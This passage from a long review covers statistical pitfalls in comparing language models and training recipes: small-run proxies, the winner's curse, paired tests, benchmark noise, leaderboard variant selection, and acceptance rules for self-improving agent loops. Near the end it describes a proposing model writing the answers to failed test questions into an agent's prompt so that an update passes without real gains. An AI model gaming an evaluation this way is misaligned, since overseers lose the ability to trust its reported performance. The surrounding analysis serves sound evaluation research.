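When three kinds of small model were trained with standard learning rates, their rankings of training recipes had correlations below 0.75 with the ranking from a tuned large model, GPT2-Large. When the small models used learning rates below 10⁻⁴, all three correlations rose above 0.92. A 125-million-parameter model with a tiny learning rate reached a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from a tuned 1-billion-parameter model.

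Tiny learning rates also consistently brought top-k regret closer to zero, for both validation loss and average benchmark accuracy. With standard learning rates, regret in validation loss could exceed 0.25 when the shortlist was short. A gap of 0.25 means the correct next token gets about 22% less probability on (geometric) average.

These are the strongest results discussed here for ranking datasets with small runs, but the choice of validation text may partly explain them. At a tiny learning rate, the ranking mostly reflects how similar the training data are to the validation text, and the main validation text came from the Pile, as did ten of the recipes. Rankings on individual benchmarks also improved, so similarity to the Pile is probably not the whole explanation. A team using the method should still choose validation text close to what the model will be used for. The experiments also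 trained on each text only once, so they do not show whether the method would detect the harm from repetition that Wang and Kanamori found.

### Rankings that change before training ends

Short runs can misrank recipes because most training schedules lower the learning rate towards the end, which can change which recipe is ahead. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared 11 optimisers and found that their loss curves could cross several times during this stage. One probable reason is that large steps add noise to the loss, so a noisier optimiser looks worse until the steps shrink. Wen and colleagues advise comparing optimisers only at the end of complete runs.

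Even when every run is completed, a ranking of optimisers can be misleading if some are better tuned than others. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe for AdamW, the usual baseline, made training up to twice as fast, which is as large as the gain claimed for many new optimisers over AdamW. Using the same settings for every optimiser does not solve the problem, because the best settings differ. The best weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small, was about 0.6 for the Lion optimiser and about 0.1 for AdamW.

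The best optimiser changed with scale, even when runs were well tuned and complete. Muon was best with 20 to 80 training tokens per parameter, but Soap and Kron overtook it at 160. The best optimisers' advantage over AdamW also shrank as models grew. At about 0.1 billion parameters, they reached a given loss up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, but at 1.2 billion they were only about 1.1 times as fast and benchmark results did not improve. Extrapolating these trends, the researchers predict, but did not test, that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with 20 tokens per parameter.

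Good settings carry over to larger runs more reliably than optimiser rankings do. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that, for most optimisers, the learning rate chosen on 2.1 billion tokens was still the best on 16.8 billion. In the 11-optimiser study, settings predicted from smaller AdamW runs gave a loss within 0.003 of the best found by a full search at 1.2 billion parameters. A team can therefore do much of its tuning in small runs, even if it needs larger ones to pick the optimiser.

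Unfinished runs appear safer for choosing data. Magnusson and colleagues found that choosing datasets by unfinished runs worked as well as choosing them by finished runs with the same compute. They used the same optimiser and schedule for every dataset, so lowering the learning rate probably affected the runs in similar ways.

### Predicting which model will fine-tune best

Many teams fine-tune a model before using it, so the recipe with the lowest loss after initial training may not produce the best final model. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, tested this with 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model. The variants differed in their training data and training task, such as predicting the next token or filling in missing passages. They fine-tuned every variant on three kinds of task and checked whether measurements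 taken before fine-tuning predicted the better model in each of the 1,225 pairs.

The usual measurement is perplexity, which increases with the loss, so a lower value means the model predicts the next token better. Perplexity picked the better model less often than random guessing would.

| Measurement before fine-tuning | Commonsense reasoning | Questions with retrieved documents | Questions from memory |
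|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on missing passages | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Score on document questions, given five examples | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Classifier combining five measurements | 75% | 73% | 75% |

The training tasks probably explain much of the failure. A variant trained to fill in missing passages may predict the next token poorly and still learn a new task well. Reversing the perplexity ranking would not be safe either, because the pattern might not hold for a different set of variants.

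In each test, the classifier in the last row learned from 30 variants that had already been fine-tuned and was tested on others, so using it requires fine-tuning a set of models first. Its accuracy was close to chance on the fifth of pairs with the smallest differences and about 90% on the fifth with the largest. It was more useful for making a shortlist, since the best model was always among its first seven or eight choices, depending on the task.

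The 80 metrics in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* are based on a candidate model's predictions of each next token in a solution written by an expert. Ten statistics summarise these predictions, including how often the expert's token was among the model's five most likely choices and how uncertain the model was. Each metric combines one of these statistics with one of eight ways of weighting the tokens, such as giving more weight to rare ones. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the right next step, so the metrics can separate models whose benchmark scores are all near zero.

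Some of the published results are for metrics chosen with knowledge of the answers, and others are for metrics tested on held-out benchmarks. For the held-out tests, the researchers chose or fitted each metric on four of six reasoning benchmarks and measured its rank correlation on the other two, repeating this for every such split.

| Metric | Chosen using all six benchmarks | Tested on new benchmarks |
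|---|---|---|
| Best single metric | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Best combination of three | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Linear ranking model using all 80 | – | 0.81 |

The right-hand column is the relevant one for a team facing a new task. For comparison, loss on general web text had a correlation of 0.36. The test was easier than choosing among entirely new models, because 60% of the 18 test models had also been used to choose or fit the metric. The test models also ranged from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, so some pairs were probably easy to rank.

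On the 25 datasets from *DataDecide*, the best of 80 metrics picked the better dataset more than 85% of the time with about 0.001% of the compute of the full-size run. The paper states that this metric was chosen after seeing the results on those same datasets. Showing how well the method works for a new choice of data would require picking the metric on some datasets and testing it on others.

When the researchers forecast benchmark accuracy within a single training run, they did choose the metrics without seeing the final result. Using these metrics from checkpoints up to step 80,000, they predicted accuracy at step 1.4 million with an average error of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 from compute. But the metrics gave the best forecast on only five of ten benchmarks, and all the checkpoints came from one model.

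### When every model gets the same preparation

Model rankings may be more stable than the evidence so far suggests. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, argue that much of the disagreement between rankings comes from unequal preparation. One model may have seen many examples similar to a benchmark during training and another very few. They therefore fine-tuned each of 61 models on a benchmark's training examples before testing it on that benchmark, and did this for 24 benchmarks.

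Without this step, the average Kendall's τ between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.52, which means they agreed on about 76% of pairs of models. With it, τ rose to 0.76, and they agreed on 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For NQ-Open, a question-answering benchmark, average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

Fine-tuning the models before both measurements also raised perplexity's average τ with benchmark rankings from 0.48 to 0.74. For base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, even perplexity measured before fine-tuning predicted the benchmark rankings afterwards (τ = 0.78). This did not hold for models that had already had such training.

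These results seem to contradict those of Zeng and colleagues, but the two studies compared different kinds of models. The 61 models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and much of their common ranking followed the amount of compute used to train them. Perplexity works well for distinguishing large models from small ones. The 50 variants were all the same size, and some had not been trained mainly on next-token prediction. Choosing among recipes for a model of fixed size is more like comparing the 50 variants.

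The range of sizes also makes it easier for benchmarks to agree, and the researchers left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning gave odd results, such as failing to improve many of the models. The results don't show that small models predict the order of large ones. They do support testing models in the state in which the team will use them, so a team that plans to fine-tune the winner should fine-tune the candidates before comparing them. Equal preparation did not require identical settings here, since Zhang and colleagues chose the best of three learning rates for each model.

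### Choosing a recipe with limited compute

Running every recipe at three or more sizes can reveal a lead that shrinks as models grow. Fitted curves did not improve decisions for the same compute in *DataDecide*, so a team should not reject a recipe with a large, steady lead because of a fitted curve. The extra sizes are most useful when the lead is changing. If the leader at the largest test size is losing ground to another recipe, the team should keep both as candidates.

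Tuning each recipe separately directly addresses the problem of unequal settings, but it multiplies the number of runs. When recipes differ only in their data, training them all at a tiny learning rate takes fewer runs, and there is good evidence that this works up to 1 billion parameters. It would not work for comparing optimisers, because each has to be judged at its own best learning rate. Optimiser comparisons need separate tuning, and their runs should finish their schedules.

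The safest way to use a small-run ranking is to keep several recipes for a larger test. Wang and Kanamori tried this with medical papers and court opinions. For each of seven repetition counts, they measured the gap between its loss and the lowest loss at 35, 50 and 80 million parameters. They then extended the trend to 520 million parameters and kept the three counts with the smallest predicted gaps. Both shortlists contained the count that turned out to be best of the seven.

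| How to choose for the 520-million-parameter model | Extra loss, medical papers | Extra loss, court opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Use the winner at 80 million | 0.854 | 2.492 |
| Test the top three at 80 million | 0.213 | 0.658 |
| Test the top three by trend | 0 | 0 |

A shortlist taken from the largest of the small models greatly reduced the loss but still missed the best number of passes. Predicting one winner from the trend was also less reliable. On the mathematical text, a fitted curve predicted that 4 passes would be best for the 520-million-parameter model, but 8 was better.

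By their estimate, the small runs and the shortlisted large ones together would take 65.6% less compute than testing all seven counts at 520 million parameters. The shortlists happened to contain low counts, which need shorter runs, so a shortlist of longer runs would save less.

A team that has enough compute for only one full-size run can still test its shortlist at an intermediate size. In the example with two curves, recipe 2 is already ahead by 0.020 at C = 10,000. Testing both recipes there would take a fifth of the compute of the final run, and the team would pick the right one.

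## Telling a better candidate from a lucky one

When a team scores several candidates and keeps the best one, the winner usually does worse on a new test. Each score is partly ability and partly luck, and the candidate in first place has probably had more luck than most. This happens even in a single round of selection on a test the team has never used before.

### Where the noise comes from

A benchmark contains only a sample of the questions a team cares about. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measures the resulting error by treating the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is

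√(p(1 − p) / n).

A model's measured score falls within two standard errors of its score on the whole pool about 95% of the time. A model that would get 60% of the pool right has a standard error of 2.2 points on a 500-question test.

This formula understates the uncertainty when questions come in related groups, because a model that misreads a passage may get every question about it wrong. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after accounting for the groups, compared with 0.44 when ignoring them.

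Language models usually sample their answers at random, so a model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. The formula already includes this noise if the model answers each question once. An automatic judge adds more noise if it grades the same answer differently on a second reading. Standard errors don't measure a judge's bias towards one candidate.

Training is random too. Repeating a run with a different seed, which changes the initial parameters or the order of the data, produces a somewhat different model. This variation is noise if the team is choosing a recipe to train again, because the benefit of a lucky seed won't carry over to the new run. If the team will instead ship the checkpoint it tested, it keeps any improvement that came from the seed.

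### The winner's curse

Suppose 20 candidates would all get exactly 60% of the pool right, and each is tested on its own random sample of 500 questions. Their scores will spread around 60% with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score will average about 64.1%, with the extra 4.1 points due entirely to luck.

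| Equal candidates, all truly at 60% | Average score of the winner |
|---|---|
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 5 | 62.5% |
| 10 | 63.4% |
| 20 | 64.1% |
| 100 | 65.5% |

If the incumbent is also truly at 60% and is tested the same way, each of the 21 models has the same chance of coming first. A team that replaces the incumbent whenever a candidate beats it would do so about 95% of the time without getting a better model.

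Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after bidders who win because they overestimated the prize. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the size of this effect on 14 public leaderboards. One was SWE-bench Verified, which tests software engineering with 500 tasks and listed 173 models in February 2026. They drew 268 tasks at random, ranked the models again, and measured how far the new winner's score on those tasks exceeded its score on all 500. They averaged this excess over 5,000 draws and scaled it down to allow for the smaller number of tasks.

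The two leaders were tied at 79.2%, and the method estimated that this score was 0.9 points too high. The top score on that leaderboard had risen 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Across the 14 leaderboards, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 points on a test with 988 tasks to 3.86 points on one with 50.

The size of the winner's curse depends on how many candidates are close to the top. The correction for the 173 models was only 0.9 points because most of them were too weak to reach first place by luck, and because models that take the same test share much of their luck.

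Xu and colleagues checked their correction by ranking models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the winner's average error from 2.38 points to 0.73. In a simulation with known true scores, it cut the average overstatement from 1.41 points to 0.21, but the typical error of a single winner's score fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55. The correction can therefore remove most of the bias without showing whether a particular winner was lucky.

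### How much of a lead is real

Real candidates are rarely all equal. If their true scores vary, part of the winner's lead is real, and the expected share is

true variance / (true variance + noise variance).

Suppose the 20 candidates' true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. The noise variance is 2.19², or 4.8, so true differences account for 1 / (1 + 4.8), or about 17%, of the variance in measured scores. A candidate that scores 3 points higher than another is probably only about half a point better. Multiplying a measured lead by this share is called shrinkage.

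In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) tested the formula on language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and Hu and Tang scored each one on 600 questions. They then picked the best version using a small random part of the 600 and rescored it on the rest. With 16 questions for picking, the real lead over the average version was between 1% and 51% of the measured lead, depending on the model and task. Across nine settings and 8 to 256 questions for picking, the formula's prediction of this share was off by 6.4 percentage points on average. It overestimated the share where a few rewrites lowered scores drastically, because it assumes a normal distribution.

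The formula requires the true variance, which a team can estimate by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the measured scores. With only 20 candidates, this estimate is poor. In the example, the measured scores would have a variance of about 5.8, give or take 1.9, so the estimate of the true variance would be 1, give or take 1.9. Hu and Tang had the same difficulty when they estimated the share from a single run's data. Shrinkage brought the winners' average lead within 0.6 points of the truth, compared with 5.0 points without it, but the estimates varied widely from run to run. Data from earlier rounds with similar candidates would make the estimate steadier.

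### Comparing candidates on the same questions

The cheapest way to reduce the noise is to give every candidate the same questions and compare their answers one question at a time. Questions that both candidates get right, or both get wrong, cancel out. If two nearly equal candidates disagree on a share q of the questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about

√(q / n).

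If two candidates disagree on 10% of the same 500 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 1.4 points. If each candidate answers a separate set of 500 questions, and each score has a standard error of 2.2 points, the standard error of the difference is √2 × 2.2, or 3.1 points. Separate tests would need almost five times as many questions to be as precise.

Pairing also weakens the winner's curse, because a set of questions that happens to be easy raises every candidate's score. The table shows both methods applied to the 20 candidates, assuming every pair of candidates disagrees on 10% of the questions.

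| | Separate questions | Same questions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of a difference | 3.1 points | 1.4 points |
| Winner's average lead if all are equal | 4.1 points | 1.9 points |
| Share of a lead that is real (true spread of 1 point) | 17% | 50% |
| Winner's measured lead over the average candidate (same spread) | 4.5 points | 2.6 points |
| Winner's real lead over the average candidate (same spread) | 0.8 points | 1.3 points |

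When the team uses the same questions, the measured lead is smaller, but the team ends up with a better model. With a perfect test, the real lead would be 1.9 points.

Miller recommends paired comparisons wherever the data allow them, and says they increase precision without requiring more data. A team can make these comparisons only if it keeps each model's result on every question. If two developers publish only their average scores, readers can't pair the results and must use the larger, unpaired standard error, even if both developers used the same test.

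If candidates sample their answers, their results may differ on much more than 10% of the questions. For example, if a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, two runs of the same test will differ on a third of them on average, with one run right and the other wrong. Averaging several answers per question reduces the noise from sampling.

### Small reasoning benchmarks

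Developers often test mathematical reasoning on the AIME, an American school competition with only 30 questions in one year's test, so each question is worth 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed for sampling answers, and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs on reasoning benchmarks. The 15 is probably the gap between the lowest and highest scores, because independent answers to 30 questions cannot have a standard deviation much above 9 points. Most of the AIME standard deviations in their main results are between 3 and 8 points.

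They then retested nine models that other groups had made by further training R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model from DeepSeek, with reinforcement learning. Over ten runs of the 2024 AIME, the original model averaged 28.7%. Open-RS1, from a project that had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several benchmarks, averaged 28.9%. Only DeepScaleR, which averaged 37.0%, improved significantly across benchmarks.

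Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for small tests. But repeated runs reduce only the noise from sampled answers, not the error from the choice of questions. If a model's chances of answering the questions correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, its score on 30 questions has a standard error of 9.1 points with one answer per question and 5.8 with ten. More answers cannot bring it below 5.3. Ten runs can show that a model is better at these 30 questions without showing that it is better at mathematics. Two of the retested models did better on the 2024 AIME, but their gains on the 2025 AIME were not significant. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, although with 30 questions a year, chance may also have contributed.

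Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that even two sets of five runs on the 2025 AIME may give different results. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) ran each combination of model and prompting strategy 30 times and found that the scores of competing strategies overlapped, so a single run of each could easily rank them wrongly.

Some tests give steadier scores. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about rules that have exceptions, tested eight models on 20 random draws of its questions. The draw made no significant difference to any model's accuracy, and about 95% of the variance in scores came from lasting differences between models and test conditions. The models differed widely in ability, which raises that percentage, so it would probably be lower for similar candidates.

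Differences in equipment can also look like differences between candidates. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same model on five computing clusters and got AIME scores up to 8 points apart. A team should test all its candidates with the same hardware, software and answer length limit.

### Choosing a test that separates candidates

More questions do not always make a better test. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, compared benchmarks by how far apart they put different models relative to how much one model's score fluctuates:

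signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score, over models trained with similar compute

noise = standard deviation / average score, over the last few checkpoints of one training run.

Dividing by the average makes benchmarks with different scales comparable. Checkpoints are convenient for measuring noise because the team has already trained them. To test whether they can stand in for separate training runs, the researchers trained 20 models with a billion parameters each that differed only in their initial parameters or the order of their data. Benchmarks that fluctuated more between checkpoints also varied more between runs.

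*DataDecide* used small training runs to rank datasets. In an analysis of its models across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with how often small models picked the better dataset. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted how often they did so.

Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints, instead of using only the final one, raised decision accuracy on a 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, using only the 16 subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points compared with using all 57. Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low ratio may indicate badly written questions, since 10 of the 20 MMLU subjects with many known errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But about seven would be expected there by chance.

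The third change was to score models by the probability they gave to the correct answer, instead of by whether they produced it. On Minerva MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the accuracy of small-model decisions rose from 51% to 90%. But this accuracy is defined using the same measure for both the small and the large models. The 90% is therefore for predicting which large model will give the correct answers more probability, and that model may not be the one that solves more problems. When Magnusson and colleagues used this measure to predict how often models answer correctly, it did not help in mathematics.

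### Publishing the best of many variants

Chatbot Arena let developers test unreleased models under anonymous names before choosing which to release. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 such variants from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4. They argue that a developer who tests many variants and publishes only the best gets an inflated score. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also enters models on the site.

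To measure the effect, they entered two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. They also simulated the gain from testing more variants, but the paper puts it at about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another.

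LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulated gain depends on a variance the researchers chose arbitrarily, and estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports a figure of this size. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high.

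LMArena also replies that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so their difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but ordinary noise produces the winner's curse. Each score had an interval of about ±20 points. If a developer entered 27 identical copies with intervals that wide, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Meta's variants were presumably not identical, and some of the gain from choosing among different variants is real. As the operators say, helping developers find their best model is a legitimate use of the site.

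The dispute is therefore about which votes count towards the published score. The operators say that the bias disappears as new votes arrive after release. LMArena's policy, published in September 2025, lets every developer test several variants, and a model tested before release keeps a preliminary score until it has enough fresh votes. Those votes test the winning variant again, but the policy does not mention discarding the earlier ones. If the earlier votes stay in the average, an equal number of new votes only halves the bias.

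Fresh votes do not reveal the scores that developers leave unpublished. Simon Willison, a software developer, objected that developers could still withdraw their weaker variants without publishing the scores, which hides useful information about how well they build models. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every variant's score and limiting how many variants a developer can test at once. Knowing the number of variants would at least let a reader estimate how much of the best score is due to selection.

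### Sizing the test, calling a tie and testing again

Before running a comparison, a team should decide what difference would matter and check that the test can detect it. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions. For a test that detects a true difference δ 80% of the time and wrongly reports a difference between equal models 5% of the time, it is

n = 7.85 × (variance of the difference on one question) / δ².

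For similar candidates, that variance is roughly the share of questions on which they disagree.

| Disagreement | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points | To detect 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,900 questions | 980 | 440 |
| 10% | 7,800 questions | 2,000 | 870 |
| 20% | 15,700 questions | 3,900 | 1,700 |

A 500-question test with 10% disagreement between two candidates can reliably detect a difference of about 4 points. Most candidate updates differ by less than that, so many comparisons will end without a clear winner.

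If no more questions are available, sampling more answers per question can help, especially when the candidates are similar. The same questions tend to be hard for similar candidates, so most of the noise in their difference comes from sampling. Suppose the sampling variance is 1/6 per model on each question, and the real difference between the candidates varies across questions with a variance of only 0.02. On 500 questions, sampling ten answers each instead of one would cut the standard error of the difference from 2.7 points to 1.0. For a single model's score, where the choice of questions matters more, ten answers would cut the standard error by only about a third. Miller warns against lowering the sampling temperature instead to make answers more repeatable, because this changes the model's behaviour and can even increase the noise from the choice of questions.

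A team choosing a recipe also needs several training seeds, because testing one run on more questions can't show whether another run would do as well. If further runs are too expensive, averaging the last few checkpoints reduces part of the training noise.

If the 95% interval for a paired difference includes zero, the team should treat the two candidates as tied, though they may not be equal. On SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues could not separate the top 13 models, and with stricter intervals the leading group grew to 29. When two new candidates tie, the team can take the cheaper one or the one with the higher score and lose little on average.

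A tie with the incumbent is a reason to keep the incumbent, particularly if most updates make the model worse. For a single candidate, Hu and Tang derive the smallest measured gain that makes a real improvement more likely than not:

threshold = (average harm of a proposed change) × (noise variance / true variance).

If proposed changes lower the score by 1 point on average, their true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the paired standard error is 1.4 points, a candidate should measure at least 2 points better than the incumbent to be accepted. If the two were tested on separate questions, the candidate would need a lead of almost 10 points. In the experiments, after the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4% to 39% of further rewrites were improvements. When improvements are that uncommon, a candidate needs a clear lead under the formula. But the formula assumes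 fresh questions for each decision. Over whole runs that reused one test, an acceptance rule based on the same reasoning did not beat accepting any measured gain.

The most direct protection against luck is to retest the winner and the incumbent on questions that played no part in the selection. The winner's earlier luck does not carry over, so the new difference between their scores is right on average. The new test should be used to judge only one candidate. If the team retests five finalists and keeps the best, the winner's curse applies again.

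Saving some questions to retest the winner makes the first ranking slightly worse. Suppose a team has 500 questions for the 20 candidates, with a true spread of 1 point. If it ranks them on all 500, the winner's true score is 1.3 points above the average candidate's. If it ranks them on 250 and saves the rest, the advantage is 1.1 points. The team can then use the saved 250 to measure the winner's gain over the incumbent without bias, but the standard error is 2.0 points, too large to confirm a gain of 1 point. With 2,000 new questions, the standard error would be 0.7 points. Only the winner and the incumbent have to answer them, so the team needs 4,000 answers, fewer than half of the 10,000 it needed to rank all 20 candidates on the original test.

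## Accepting one update after another on the same test

When a candidate wins, it becomes the incumbent, and the next candidate has to beat it. Teams usually run that comparison on the same test, because new questions cost money. The error rates for a single comparison assume that the questions had no influence on the candidates. That assumption fails from the second round on, because each later candidate starts from a model that was chosen partly because it happened to suit those questions.

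The problem is most serious for self-improving agents, where a language model proposes changes to the agent's instructions, tools or code, and a program keeps the changes that raise the score. The program can accept or reject hundreds of changes based on one small test without anyone checking its decisions.

### How scores give away the answers

Suppose a test has 500 yes-or-no questions, and a team that knows none of the answers submits 100 sets of random guesses and learns only the score of each set. The best set will score about 55.6% because of the ordinary winner's curse. The team can do better by keeping each set that scored above 50%, reversing every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, and taking a majority vote on each question. The vote will score about 64% on this test but only 50% on new questions. With 500 sets, the best single set will score about 57%, but the vote will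 score about 79%.

Each score reveals a little about the answers, and the vote combines this information. If a team fixes k models in advance and tests them on n questions, the best score overstates that model's true performance by an amount that grows with √(log k / n). If later models can depend on earlier scores, the error can grow with √(k / n). Blum and Hardt (2015) point out in *The Ladder* that the leaderboards of Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions, had this weakness.

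Statisticians study this problem as adaptive data analysis. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proves that an analyst can safely reuse held-out data, however she chooses each new query, if she sees the data only through a method called Thresholdout. The method adds enough random noise to its estimates that no single example has much influence on them. The size of the data still limits how many queries she can make.

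Blum and Hardt's solution, the Ladder, reveals fewer scores. The leaderboard publishes a new score, rounded to a multiple of a fixed step, only if the score beats the competitor's previous best by more than that step. Otherwise it shows the previous best again. With a step of 2 points and a previous best of 70%, submissions that score 71.5% and 40% both show as 70%.

The Ladder works because it limits what a competitor can learn. If 100 submissions each get a yes or a no, there are about 10³⁰ possible sequences of answers. If no more than five answers can be yes, there are only about 79 million. Fewer possible sequences mean fewer models that the competitor could build in response, so one error bound can cover them all. Blum and Hardt prove that the error of the best published score is at most of the order of

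(log(kn) / n)^(1/3),

which grows very slowly with the number of submissions, k.

This guarantee is too loose for small tests. For 100 submissions on 500 questions, the formula allows an error of about 42 points at 95% confidence, even with the best choice of step. With 50,000 questions, it still allows about 9 points. The Ladder did much better in practice. When Blum and Hardt attacked the Ladder and Kaggle's method with submissions designed to inflate the score, the Ladder's error stayed small while Kaggle's grew rapidly.

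The guarantee also weakens if one competitor uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. By the same reasoning, a company whose ten teams separately improve their models on one test would need about ten times as many questions as one with a single team.

### Why years of reuse did little harm to ImageNet

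Reuse has done less damage to some famous benchmarks than the theory allows. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image recognition benchmarks that researchers had used intensively for almost a decade. The new sets were made by closely following the original procedures. Models were significantly less accurate on them but stayed in almost exactly the same order, and each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If the later models had mostly fitted the old test, their gains should have shrunk on the new one. The paper suggests that accuracy fell because the new images were harder.

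Blum and Hardt also found little overfitting in the submissions to one Kaggle competition, on judging the quality of photographs. The leaderboard's errors were generally no larger than chance would produce, and the Ladder would have ranked the submissions in nearly the same order.

These results are good evidence that reusing a test doesn't have to ruin a ranking, but an automated loop works under worse conditions. ImageNet's usual test has 50,000 images, so a model with 75% accuracy has a standard error of about 0.2 points. On a test with 40 questions, a model with 60% accuracy has a standard error of 7.7 points. The image models were also easy to rank because they differed widely in accuracy, while two versions of a prompt may be almost equally good. Finally, the model that proposes the next change is often given the questions the last version failed, which reveal far more about the test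 than a score does.

### Betting on each disagreement

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes an acceptance rule for loops that test one update after another on the same questions. The usual rule is to keep a change if the score went up. Suppose a candidate is only as good as the incumbent, and the two disagree on four of 40 questions. The candidate scores higher if it wins at least three of those four, so the usual rule accepts it about 31% of the time (5/16).

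PACE compares the candidate and the incumbent on the same questions and treats each disagreement as a bet:

1. The candidate starts with a wealth of 1.
2. If only the candidate is right, its wealth grows by half (× 1.5).
3. If only the incumbent is right, the candidate's wealth falls by half (× 0.5).
4. If the wealth reaches 20, the candidate replaces the incumbent. If the questions run out first, the incumbent stays.

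If the candidate is no better, it wins at most half of the disagreements, so the wealth does not grow on average. A gambler who starts a fair game with $1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, and for the same reason the chance of a false acceptance is at most 5%. This limit applies to the whole sequence of bets, so the team can check the wealth after every question and stop as soon as it reaches 20.

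| Losses | Wins needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 |

Eight straight wins bring the wealth to 25.6, and 12 wins with two losses bring it to 32.4. With 12 wins and three losses it ends at 16.2, which is not enough unless it reached 20 earlier.

These requirements are severe on a small test. If a 40-question test uses each question once, the smallest lead that can pass is 20 points, from eight wins and no losses. Adding questions would not help every candidate, because with bets of one half, wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of the disagreements. A candidate that wins 60% is a real improvement, but it will probably never be accepted. Smaller bets would fix this but slow down decisions when the improvement is large.

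### What PACE achieved

ZayxShawn tested the rule on agents that solved school mathematics problems using Qwen2.5, a family of small language models. In each round, another model proposed an edit to the agent's prompt, and the rule accepted or rejected it based on a test of 40 questions. A separate set of 120 questions then showed whether each accepted edit had helped. In some runs, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it could produce one large improvement. In the other runs, no large improvement was available.

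| Model size and situation | Accepted per run, simple rule | Of these, did not help | Accepted per run, PACE | Change in accuracy, simple rule | Change in accuracy, PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, one large gain available | 3.4 | 42% | 1.0 | +57 points | +57 points |
| 3 billion, one large gain available | 3.0 | 30% | 1.0 | +54 | +74 |
| 0.5 billion, no large gain | 20.7 | 82% | 0.3 | −5 | 0 |
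| 1.5 billion, no large gain | 15.3 | 72% | 0.3 | −3 | −1 |
| 3 billion, no large gain | 13.3 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When there was a large gain, PACE accepted it every time and accepted nothing else. It also used about 18% fewer evaluations than the simple rule, because it could stop early. Its 20-point advantage with the largest model is uncertain, since the simple rule's results varied by 30 points across the five runs. The two rules differed most clearly in how many useless edits they accepted. These edits often did little harm to accuracy, but each one changed the agent without good reason.

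Most of this benefit would come from any reasonable test. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions matched PACE when there was a large gain, and accepted fewer than one edit per run when there was not. PACE also missed part of a smaller gain when ZayxShawn used a milder harmful instruction. It gained 14 points and the simple rule gained 18, although 17% of the simple rule's accepted edits did not help.

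The evidence comes from one independent researcher, who tested only prompt edits on one family of small models, with three to five runs per setting. With 120 audit questions, small improvements are also hard to tell from small losses, so some of the labels are probably wrong.

The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately. If a loop tests 100 useless candidates, it may accept up to five on average. A more basic problem is that being able to stop early does not make it safe to reuse the questions. Suppose the proposing model sees eight questions that the agent failed and writes their answers into the prompt. The candidate wins all eight, loses none, and passes, though it is no better on new questions. ZayxShawn says the theorem does not cover this kind of dependence between rounds and that only the experiments address it.

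### Counting what an update breaks

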